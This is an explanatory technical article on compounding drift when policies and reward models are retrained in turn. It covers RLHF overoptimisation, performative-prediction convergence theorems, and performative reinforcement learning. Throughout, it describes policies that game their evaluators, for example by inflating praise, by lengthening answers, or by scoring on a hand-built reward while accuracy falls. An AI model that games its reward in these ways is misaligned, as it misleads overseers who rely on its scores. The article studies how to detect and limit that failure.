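# Compounding drift when policies and reward models are retrained in turn

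## How a policy and its evaluator are retrained in turn

Compounding drift is a possible failure of AI systems that developers train in repeated rounds. The system gets worse over many rounds, although each round passes its checks. Such a system consists of a policy, the model whose behaviour the developers are training, such as a chat assistant, and an evaluator, which scores the policy's outputs. In each round, the policy produces outputs, people or another model label them, and the developers retrain the evaluator on the labels, then train the next version of the policy on the evaluator's scores. An error in the evaluator can therefore pass into the policy, and from there into the data for the next evaluator.

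The best-known loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a network learned to predict their choices, and a policy trained on those predictions while people continued to supply new comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, where the evaluator is often a fixed rule.

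The initial policy is π_0, and the policy after round k is π_k. The evaluator in round k is V_k. They come in the order π_0, V_1, π_1, V_2, π_2 and so on. U is true utility, the quality that people want, and U(π) is its average over the outputs of policy π. Nobody can measure U directly, and the evaluator only estimates it.

### One round for a chat assistant

Suppose a user asks the assistant how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt. The policy π_0 writes two answers and a rater picks the better one. The developers repeat this for thousands of prompts.

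The choices then train a reward model, an evaluator that gives each answer a numerical score. A statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[V(x, A) − V(x, B)]).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

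In the last step the policy trains to maximise

average V_1 score of its answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_0).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls an exponential tilt of the starting model:

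π_1(y | x) is proportional to π_0(y | x) × e^(V_1(x, y)/β).

The tilt can be strong. Suppose π_0 opens 10% of its answers by praising the user's question, V_1 gives those answers one undeserved point, answers with and without praise are otherwise alike, and β is 0.5. Retraining then multiplies the odds of praise by e², about 7.4, so 45% of π_1's answers open with it.

### The second round, and why there is one

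Round two repeats the same steps, except that π_1 now writes the answers that the raters compare. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed this and called it "iterated online RLHF". The proposal was meant to address a weakness in the company's reward models. The team split its comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the model that the policies weren't trained against gave lower scores. The team attributed this to a lack of data on high-scoring answers. The best current policy writes such answers, so the team planned to collect new comparisons of its answers, mix them with the old ones, train a new reward model and a new policy, and repeat the process indefinitely.

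The underlying problem is overoptimisation: the evaluator's score rises while true utility stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a simulation. A large fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

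R(d) = d (a − b log d),

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on this curve but did not give it a better curve, though the result may depend on the training settings.

Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. If a score is quality plus random error, the top-scoring answers will have errors that raised their scores. That alone would slow the gains but not reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model favours length and the policy learns to write answers far longer than any in that data.

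Developers could only partly avoid this by collecting far more comparisons at the start, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). A reward model generally cannot represent human judgement exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers that π_0 tends to write. Once the policy writes different answers, another approximation would fit better, and training on unlimited data from π_0 would not produce it.

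Collecting more comparisons also improves the policy less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 40%. Their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs of answers to compare knows nothing yet about which answers are good. Sampling new pairs from an improved policy breaks that assumption, which is perhaps the best reason to expect more from a second round than from a larger first one.

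Overoptimisation still occurs in practice. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy was trained against a learned preference model with 8 billion parameters, without the method's safeguard against drift. Its win rate on an outside benchmark fell by about 8 points between the second and fifth passes through the data. Overoptimisation can also occur when the evaluator is not learned. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a hand-built reward that gave separate points for searching, citing sources and keeping to a format. The model earned those points while its accuracy on held-out questions fell.

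A frozen evaluator does not always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it, and trained a small policy against it. In runs of 25,600 samples each, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The runs were short and the tasks had an answer key, so the result is weak evidence of how long a frozen reward would last for a chat assistant whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong.

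The oldest example supports retraining. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their feedback at the start, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless volleys. They concluded that feedback has to continue during training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that refreshing feedback too often wastes labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

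### What retraining makes dependent on the policy

Gao and colleagues also calculated the expected gain from retraining. If the distance d is split into k rounds of length d/k, each with a new reward model, the results add up to d (a − b log d + b log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single long round would yield. This calculation requires that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay the same, so that V_2 is as accurate near π_1 as V_1 was near π_0. That is not guaranteed, because π_1 determines which answers V_2 learns from.

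In the earlier example of an assistant whose reward model overrates praise, the comparisons that bear directly on the error are those between an answer with praise and one without. These make up 18% of random pairs from π_0 and about half of random pairs from π_1. If the raters give praise no undeserved credit, V_2 is trained on much more evidence about this error than V_1 was, and the error should shrink.

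Now suppose that the labels repeat the error, perhaps because the raters like praise too, and that each round measures its KL penalty from the latest policy. The share of answers with praise goes from 10% to 45%, then 86%, then 98%. By that time only about 4% of pairs contain the contrast, and even perfect raters would have little to work with. (If every round measured the penalty from π_0 instead, the same error would hold the share at 45%.)

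*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes how features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data while underrated ones disappear, and how the errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. Anthropic's team had a similar worry, so it collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the answers diverse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call the two-way influence between policy and reward model "dynamic coupling" and argue that ordinary training methods, which treat the current reward model as fixed, can reinforce the errors they exploit.

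Developers partly control how much of one round carries over to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) identifies three decisions: whether the new reward model trains on all the comparisons so far or only on recent ones, whether its scores replace those of earlier reward models or are combined with them, and whether the policy continues from its latest version or restarts from its initial one. Some newer systems link the policy and its evaluator more closely. In *CAFE* (2026), a single language model serves as both a search agent and its critic, and training alternates 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one preference update, for five cycles.

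### Where the labels come from

In the praise example everything turned on whether the labels corrected the error or repeated it. Three sources of labels differ on exactly this.

Outside labels, such as new human ratings or the results of running a program's tests, do not depend on the current policy or evaluator. They can be wrong, but a mistake in V_1 does not by itself cause the same mistake in the next batch. The policy still influences which outputs receive a label.

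A fixed model can do the labelling instead, as when developers replace human raters with a language model that they never update. Its errors stay the same, so the policy meets the same blind spots in every round. The gold reward models in simulations are also fixed, but their labels are correct by definition because the experimenters define U as the gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up therefore leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what people want. Success in such a simulation is much weaker evidence about loops with a fallible judge than about loops with good outside labels.

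The third source is the policy or the evaluator itself. Ackermann and colleagues discuss an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers with "pseudo-labels", guesses that stand in for human choices. (Their own method collects no new labels. It reuses the old human ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write.) With pseudo-labels, an error in one round can become the training target of the next, with nothing to contradict it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* calls the general difficulty with AI feedback a bootstrapping problem, since someone must first ensure that the model giving the feedback is aligned.

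### Compounding drift and three questions about the loop

Compounding drift, then, is a loss of true utility that grows with the number of rounds although each round passes its own test. In symbols, U(π_0) − U(π_k) grows with k, while every round satisfies a condition such as

V_k(π_k) ≥ V_k(π_{k−1}) − ε.

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest loss that can still pass the test as "no worse". The test compares two consecutive policies with the evaluator in use at the time. The overall loss is measured in U, from the first policy to the last.

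Compounding drift differs from a single bad update because there may be no round that stands out as the one to undo. By contrast, the question-answering system with the hand-built reward went wrong within one training run. A check of held-out accuracy revealed the problem, and the developers could go back to an earlier version.

Compounding drift also differs from a change in people's preferences, which may shift over time for reasons unrelated to the loop, as *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) observes. Such a shift changes U itself. Developers who have kept π_0 can partly distinguish the two by asking today's raters to compare its answers with those of π_k. If the raters prefer π_0's answers, changing preferences are a poor explanation, since π_k was trained on more recent feedback.

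Whether the loop settles, whether it settles somewhere good, and whether each step is safe are separate questions, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. A policy is performatively stable if retraining on its own data would leave it unchanged. A stable policy can still be bad. The assistant above, for example, would settle once all its answers contained praise. A step is safe if π_k is no worse than π_{k−1}, up to some tolerance and some chance of error, but small losses can compound over many safe steps. A policy that loses half a percent of its utility per round passes a one-percent tolerance every time, yet has lost 22% after fifty rounds. A loop can also move among equally good policies forever, never settling but leaving nobody worse off.

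## When repeated retraining settles down

Some predictions change the thing they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and ask what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on its customers' latest behaviour. Most mathematical work on whether a retraining loop settles starts from their theory, though they did not write it with reward models in mind.

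The theory is based on a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every model, but here it depends on the model. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it depends only on the current model, not on any deployed earlier.

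Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number for how badly model θ predicts the example z. The formal name for retraining is repeated risk minimisation:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it would itself induce. Only optimality accounts for how the data would change with the model.

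Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + sX + εθX, where s is the coin's bias without the prediction's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = s/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = s/(1 − 2ε). With s = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are 0.14 and 0.25. The optimal model overstates the bias, which is only 0.175 when θ = 0.25. But its loss is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230), because a larger θ makes the coins more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to predict.

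Performative optimality is therefore a standard of accuracy, not of true utility. A reward model that pushed its policy towards answers that are easy to rank would do well by this standard, even if the answers were useless.

### Why the loop converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε, which is unrelated to the approval-test tolerance called ε earlier. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The second is the smoothness L. Moving an example by a distance d changes the slope of the loss with respect to θ by at most Ld. The third is the strong convexity μ, which requires the loss to be shaped like a bowl whose slope grows by at least μ for every unit of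 distance from the bottom.

Take any two models θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. The theorem states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/μ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εL/μ is below one, retraining is a contraction, and the loop converges to a single stable point from any start.

The proof is short if one ignores the edges of the parameter space. The average loss over D(θ′) has slope zero at G(θ′), because G(θ′) is its minimum. Switching from D(θ′) to D(θ) moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the slope at G(θ′) becomes at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. The new average loss has its minimum at G(θ) and curvature of at least μ, so its slope at G(θ′) is also at least μ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Combining the two bounds and dividing by μ gives the inequality. If θ′ is the stable point, retraining leaves it where it is, and the distance from θ_t to it shrinks to at most εL/μ times its previous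 value in every round.

The ratio strongly affects how many rounds retraining takes to settle. With a ratio of 0.5, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value in seven rounds. With 0.8 it takes 21 rounds, and with 0.95 it takes 90. These figures also assume unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, but only for ratios below one half, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

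A loop that never settles is easy to build. Suppose a model is trained under squared error to predict a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining moves the prediction to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining moves the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable point exists, and because the outcome jumps at θ = 1/2, no finite sensitivity covers this case.

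Weak feedback alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ. For any fixed y, the loss is linear in θ, so each retraining moves θ to the end of the range with the opposite sign. Starting from 1, the sequence is 1, −1, 1, −1, even if ε is one in a million. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining may not converge if the loss isn't smooth, the loss isn't strongly convex, or the ratio isn't below one.

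When the ratio is above one, stable points can be hard to find by any method, not just retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable point can be PPAD-hard when the ratio is slightly above one. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but researchers believe no fast general method exists for finding one.

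*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that the known convergence rates are the best possible when retraining uses only the latest data, and that methods that also use data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems. In the example with the alternating predictions, a model that starts at 1 and then trains on all the data seen so far predicts 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching the performative optimum of 1/2.

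Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, turn this into a general result with no condition on how the data react to the model. The developer retrains on all past data for T rounds, then deploys one of the resulting versions at random. This mixture is stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture induces, up to a shortfall that shrinks roughly like log(T)/T if the loss is strongly convex. The proof relies on the fact that retraining on all past data already has a guarantee against an opponent who picks each example after seeing the model, and data that only react to the model can't be worse than that.

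This is a weaker kind of stability. The individual versions may keep differing from each other, and the guarantee covers the random choice among them, not the latest version, which is the one developers normally ship.

### A stable point can be the worst one

A model at a stable point can still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/μ of every optimal one, where L_z bounds how fast the loss itself changes with the data, so the two are close if L_z is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the bound is useless and retraining converges to the worst model available.

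In a one-dimensional version of their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, every example z equals 0.8θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Then L = μ = 1 and the ratio is 0.8, so the theorem applies. Retraining gives θ_{t+1} = 0.8θ_t, so a loop that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and converges to 0. Each model's loss on its own data is −0.3θ², which rises from −0.30 to −0.19 to −0.12 and approaches 0. Lower loss is better, so retraining converges to the worst model in the range by this measure.

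Yet each new model beats the old one on the current data. In the first round, where z = 0.8, the old model has a loss of −0.30 and the new one −0.32. After the developers deploy the new model, the data shift to z = 0.64 and its loss rises to −0.19. Anyone who compared the two models on the current data would approve every update, even though performance worsens in every round as the loop settles.

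Miller and colleagues show that this happens in their example whenever ε lies between μ/(2L) and μ/L. Below μ/(2L), and under a further condition on how the data respond, a model's loss on the data it brings about is itself bowl-shaped, so developers can search for the optimum directly. Retraining alone isn't enough for that search, because developers also have to learn how the data would respond to models they haven't deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can confirm a model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether it changes, but to confirm it is optimal they have to know how every other model would do on the data that model would bring about.

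### Hardt's stable signal

The theorem requires the model's influence on the data to be small, and one way to reduce that influence is to mix in data that does not depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if such data makes up a share α of each round, the ratio falls to (1 − α)εL/μ. A loop with a ratio of 1.5 would converge if half of each round's data did not depend on the model, since the ratio would then be 0.75.

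Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the influence to be as strong as one likes and assumes instead that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The running example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer, but the quality of the video matters too. If f_t is the model deployed in round t, the average outcome for an input x is

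a f*(x) + b f_t(x).

Here f* is the stable signal (the video's quality), a > 0 is its strength and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform then picks f_{t+1} to minimise the average of (f(x) − y)² + c f(x)², where y is the observed outcome and c weights the penalty on large predictions.

The solution comes from treating each input separately. Let m be the average outcome at x and v the new prediction there. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is (v − m)² + cv². Its derivative, 2(v − m) + 2cv, is zero at v = m/(1 + c). Substituting for m gives

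f_{t+1} = (a f* + b f_t)/(1 + c).

How often an input comes up changes its weight in the average but not the best prediction for it. The model may therefore change the mix of inputs in any way, as long as no input disappears. This is the main difference from Perdomo and colleagues, for whom any shift in the data counts towards ε.

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives the fixed point, a f*/(1 + c − b). Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by b/(1 + c), so the loop converges from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + c.

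Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 1.2, so that the feedback is six times as strong as the signal. Without a penalty, the error grows by 20% per round. A model that starts from zero predicts 0.2f*, then 0.44f*, 0.73f* and 1.07f*, and its predictions keep growing without limit. Any mistake in the first model also grows, to about six times its original size after ten rounds. With a penalty of c = 0.5, the error is multiplied by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 each round. It falls to 11% of its original size after ten rounds and 1% after twenty, and the predictions approach 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, times f*. The predicted values are then off by a third, but the videos are ranked correctly. Penalties of this kind are usually used to prevent overfitting, but here the data are unlimited and the penalty serves only to limit the feedback.

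With the same numbers and no penalty, the fixed point is 0.2f*/(1 − 1.2) = −f*. A platform that predicted the exact reverse of quality would make its prediction come true, because 0.2f* − 1.2f* = −f*. This model ranks every video backwards, yet it is performatively stable, meaning that retraining would leave it unchanged. Even the slightest deviation from it would grow, however.

Even with a suitable penalty, the correct ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every input. Hardt also works out the case where the feedback strength b varies by input. Each prediction then converges separately to s(x)/(1 + c − b(x)), where s(x) is the stable part of the outcome. With c = 0.5, a video with a stable part of 0.2 and feedback of 0.3 settles at 0.17. A video with a stable part of 0.1 and feedback of 1.2 settles at 0.33, so it ranks higher. Retraining still settles, but it favors videos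 the platform can amplify more.

If only the ranking matters, developers can replace the penalty with normalisation, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that when feedback is positive and uniform, the predictions turn towards f* however large b is, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the two by at most b/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 1.2 that factor is 0.86, so a model that starts at a right angle to f* is within about 5 degrees of it after twenty rounds.

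Developers rarely know b, but in this model they can measure it. Subtracting one update from the next removes the stable signal:

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = [b/(1 + c)] (f_{t+1} − f_t).

Two successive updates are enough to work out the signal. In the example with the penalty, a model that starts at zero moves by 0.133f* and then by 0.107f*. The second move is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + c = 1.5 gives b = 1.2. The stable part then follows from the update rule. The method works even if the loop is diverging, so developers could in principle stop after two rounds.

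Feedback that changes over time makes the method for estimating b unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the loop unstable. If |b_t|/(1 + c) stays below some q < 1 for every input and in every round, the gap between two loops that started from different models shrinks to at most q times its previous size each round, so both approach the same moving path. If the signal and the feedback eventually settle, so does the loop, and if they repeat in a cycle, the loop settles into a cycle too. The estimate becomes unreliable because the difference between two updates now depends on the change in feedback as well as its strength. For example, if a model starts at f*, with a = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and b drops from 1.2 in the first round to 1.1 in the second, the predictions go from 1 to 0.933 to 0.818 times f*. The formula then returns b = 2.6, more than twice the true value in either round.

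### Real data among generated data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in real text, P_t the distribution according to the model after round t, and λ the share of the new training data that the model generated. With unlimited data, training reproduces the distribution of the training set, so

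P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t,

and the distance to P* shrinks by the factor λ in each round. Even with only 10% real text, the error halves about every seven rounds. With no real text at all, the model stays where it is. (With finite samples it could also lose rare kinds of text, which this calculation leaves out.)

The error can still go to zero if the share of real text falls over time, as long as it falls slowly enough that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original error remains forever, even though every round contains some real data.

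When a model trains on its own outputs, keeping old data slows the correction of early errors, a drawback that does not appear in the results on reusing data from earlier rounds. Suppose that developers never discard anything and add r units of real text and g units of generated text per round. Hardt shows that the error then falls only like t^(−r/(r + g)), where t is the number of rounds. If 10% of each addition is real, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, because the old generated text stays in the pool and the real text has to outweigh all of it. A growing pool can therefore steady a loop that would otherwise swing back and forth, but it can also preserve early mistakes for a very long time if the loop trains on its own outputs.

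### What carries over to a reward model

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues connect the original theory to RLHF by treating the reward model as the deployed model and D(θ) as the distribution of prompts and answers from a policy trained against it. A reward model would be stable if developers could train a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's answers, and get the same reward model back. In their view, such a reward model would not be overoptimised. That is true for overoptimisation that comes from unfamiliar answers, but a reward model that faithfully copies its raters' mistakes can also be stable.

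Wolf and colleagues then argue that the convergence theorem generally does not apply. A small change in the reward model can greatly change which policy is best, so the map from reward model to data has no useful bound on its sensitivity. They remark on this without proving it, but Xu (2025) proves a similar result in *The Policy Cliff*. If two actions tie for the highest long-run reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best choice. The optimal policy then jumps, even if it is defined to choose evenly among tied actions.

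Xu also shows that adding a bonus for randomness to training removes the jump. If the bonus has weight w, the policy moves by at most 1/(2w(1 − γ)) times the largest change in reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The KL penalty in RLHF should have a similar effect. Neither paper calculates this, but for answers that receive a single score, the same argument gives a bound of 1/(2β) times the largest change in score, where β is the penalty's weight. With β = 0.5, changing every score by up to 0.1 can shift at most 10% of the policy's probability. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, and at that setting the bound reaches 100% once scores change by 0.0002. So the sensitivity is finite with a KL penalty, but it may be far too large for the theorem. A real training run stops well short of the optimal policy, which probably makes the practical sensitivity smaller.

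Strong convexity also fails. Farina and Perdomo note that the ordinary log loss, the kind reward models use, isn't strongly convex unless developers add a penalty. Another obstacle is that the distribution map has no memory, so it fits a loop that restarts the policy from π_0 in every round but not one that continues from the latest policy. In the earlier praise example, the loop reached a bad stable point when every round measured its KL penalty from π_0, but praise kept spreading when each round measured it from the latest policy.

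Failing the theorem's conditions doesn't mean that a loop diverges, of course. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, whose labels came from a fixed gold reward model, the gap between the reward model and the gold score narrowed over four rounds. (Performative reinforcement learning, in which the environment itself reacts to the policy, has convergence theorems of its own.)

Hardt's model may be the better guide, because it allows the inputs to shift arbitrarily. Hardt does not apply it to reward models, so the extension here is an extrapolation that no experiment has tested. The mathematics fits quite well, though. Hardt proves that the same update, with c = 0, holds for yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds are a f* + b f_t, and the Bradley–Terry formula is of this type. Suppose that the log-odds of a label favouring answer A over answer B are

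a [U(x, A) − U(x, B)] + b [V_k(x, A) − V_k(x, B)].

Retraining then gives V_{k+1} = aU + bV_k, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Outside labels serve as the stable signal, and b measures how much the labels repeat the previous reward model, V_k.

When careful human raters don't know the reward model's scores, b is close to 0, and the new reward model equals aU after one round, however far the policy has moved. If the last reward model supplies all the labels, a is 0 and b is 1, and nothing improves. The value of b can exceed 1 when a judge exaggerates. For example, if the last reward model gave an answer a 73% chance of winning and the judge gives it 77%, the answer's lead grows from 1 point to 1.2. An undeserved 1-point bonus for praise would shrink to 0.03 points after five rounds with b = 0.5, but would grow to 2.5 points with this judge. A penalty on large scores would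 help limit that growth, although for this kind of loss its effect isn't exactly a division by 1 + c.

A signal can be stable without being accurate, because stability only requires that it not depend on the current model. If a fixed language model that scores praise highly labels every round, the signal is perfectly stable, but the loop will converge towards that model's preferences instead of U.

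The weakest part of the analogy is probably the claim that the mix of inputs doesn't matter. That claim holds only with unlimited data, inputs that never disappear, and a reward model flexible enough to be right about every answer at once. In the praise example, the pairs that could correct the error had almost disappeared by the third round, and Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models are generally not that flexible. So the mix of answers the policy writes affects what the reward model learns even if every label is correct, and Wolf and colleagues' objection about sudden jumps in the policy applies again.

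## Reinforcement learning when the environment reacts to the policy

A recommender system can change what its users like, and a self-driving car can change how nearby pedestrians behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends performative prediction to policies like these, which take a series of actions instead of making one prediction. Deploying such a policy can change both the rewards for its actions and the states they lead to, so each round of retraining solves a different decision problem. The theory is relevant to RLHF because retraining a reward model also changes the rewards that the next policy faces.

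### States, actions and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that doing so leads to state s′. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount γ is below one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In performative reinforcement learning, r and P both depend on the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal for the r and P that result from deploying it.

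Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, d(s, a), which is the discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. With γ = 0.9 all the entries together add up to 10. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy's probability of choosing a there. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a), which is linear in d. But not every d is possible, because visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals:

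Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s.

In each round the developers observe the rewards r_t and transitions P_t that the last policy produced. They then choose, among the occupancy measures possible under P_t, the one that maximises

Σ r_t(s, a) d(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².

The second term is a penalty that favours spreading visits over many states and actions.

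An example with one state and two actions, adapted from Mandal and colleagues, shows why the penalty is there. A policy that takes action a with probability θ makes a worth 0.5 − 0.2θ and b worth 0.5 + 0.2θ. Without a penalty, b is the better action whenever θ is above zero, so retraining moves θ to 0. There the two actions tie and retraining may pick either, so the loop can jump away again. (The only stable policy, θ = 0, earns 0.5 per step, while θ = 1/4 would earn 0.525, so stable and optimal policies differ here too.) With the penalty and γ = 0.9, the best response is

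θ_{t+1} = 0.5 − 0.02 θ_t/λ, or 0 if that is negative.

With λ = 0.04, a loop that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.31 and converges to 1/3. With λ = 0.01 it alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever.

### How strong the penalty has to be

The convergence theorem uses two sensitivities. If the occupancy measure moves by some distance, the rewards move by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With S states, retraining is a contraction if

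λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5S ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) restates this bound without its constants, as S^{5/2} ε/(1 − γ)⁴. For 10 states and a discount factor of 0.9, S^{5/2} is 316 and (1 − γ)⁴ is 0.0001, so λ must exceed about 3.2 million times the sensitivity. The original constants raise this threshold to 7.6 million times ε_r plus 190 million times ε_p.

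Such a penalty makes the policy almost ignore its rewards. Suppose there are four actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sensitivity is 0.01. Even the milder version of the bound then requires λ to be about 32,000. Completing the square shows that the best d is the possible occupancy measure closest to r_t/λ, which is nearly zero when λ is this large. The policy therefore spreads its visits as evenly as the transitions allow, and no change in the rewards can move any entry of d by more than about 0.0002. Rank and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces the total reward by at most λ/(2(1 − γ)²), which is 50λ here. Since the total reward can't exceed 10, that guarantee is informative only if λ is below 0.2, and at λ = 0.2 the milder bound allows a sensitivity of only about 6 in 100 million.

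The bound is far too pessimistic when only the rewards react. The set of possible occupancy measures is then the same in every round. Moving two points to their closest points in a fixed convex set never pushes them further apart, so each round multiplies the distance between two loops by at most ε_r/λ. Any λ above ε_r is therefore enough for convergence, whereas the bound requires 7.6 million times ε_r. In the example with two actions, ε_r is 0.02, and the loop changes from converging to cycling at exactly λ = 0.02.

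When the transitions react to the policy, the set of possible occupancy measures also changes, so Mandal and colleagues need a longer proof. They assign each state a Lagrange multiplier for its visit equation, bound how far the multipliers move between rounds, and translate the result back into occupancy measures. The theorem seems too strong here, because there may be no sufficient penalty when the transitions react strongly.

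Suppose every reward is zero, so the policy is trained only to spread out its visits. In the start state it takes action a or b, each of which leads to room X or room Y, and it then stays in that room forever whatever it does. The action that the last policy favoured now always leads to X, while the other leads to X or Y with equal chance. To even out its visits to the two rooms, the new policy takes the other action about 96% of the time (with γ = 0.9). The two actions then swap transitions, the next policy switches its preference in response, and the cycle never ends. This happens for any value of λ, because the penalty is the only term left in the objective. It also happens if the transitions change gradually between the two extremes, in which case ε_p is only about 0.8.

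This case contradicts the claim that a large enough λ always brings convergence, and none of the papers discusses it. The proof probably fails where it bounds the dual variables by 3S/(1 − γ)², which does not depend on λ. In this example, the dual variables grow in proportion to λ.

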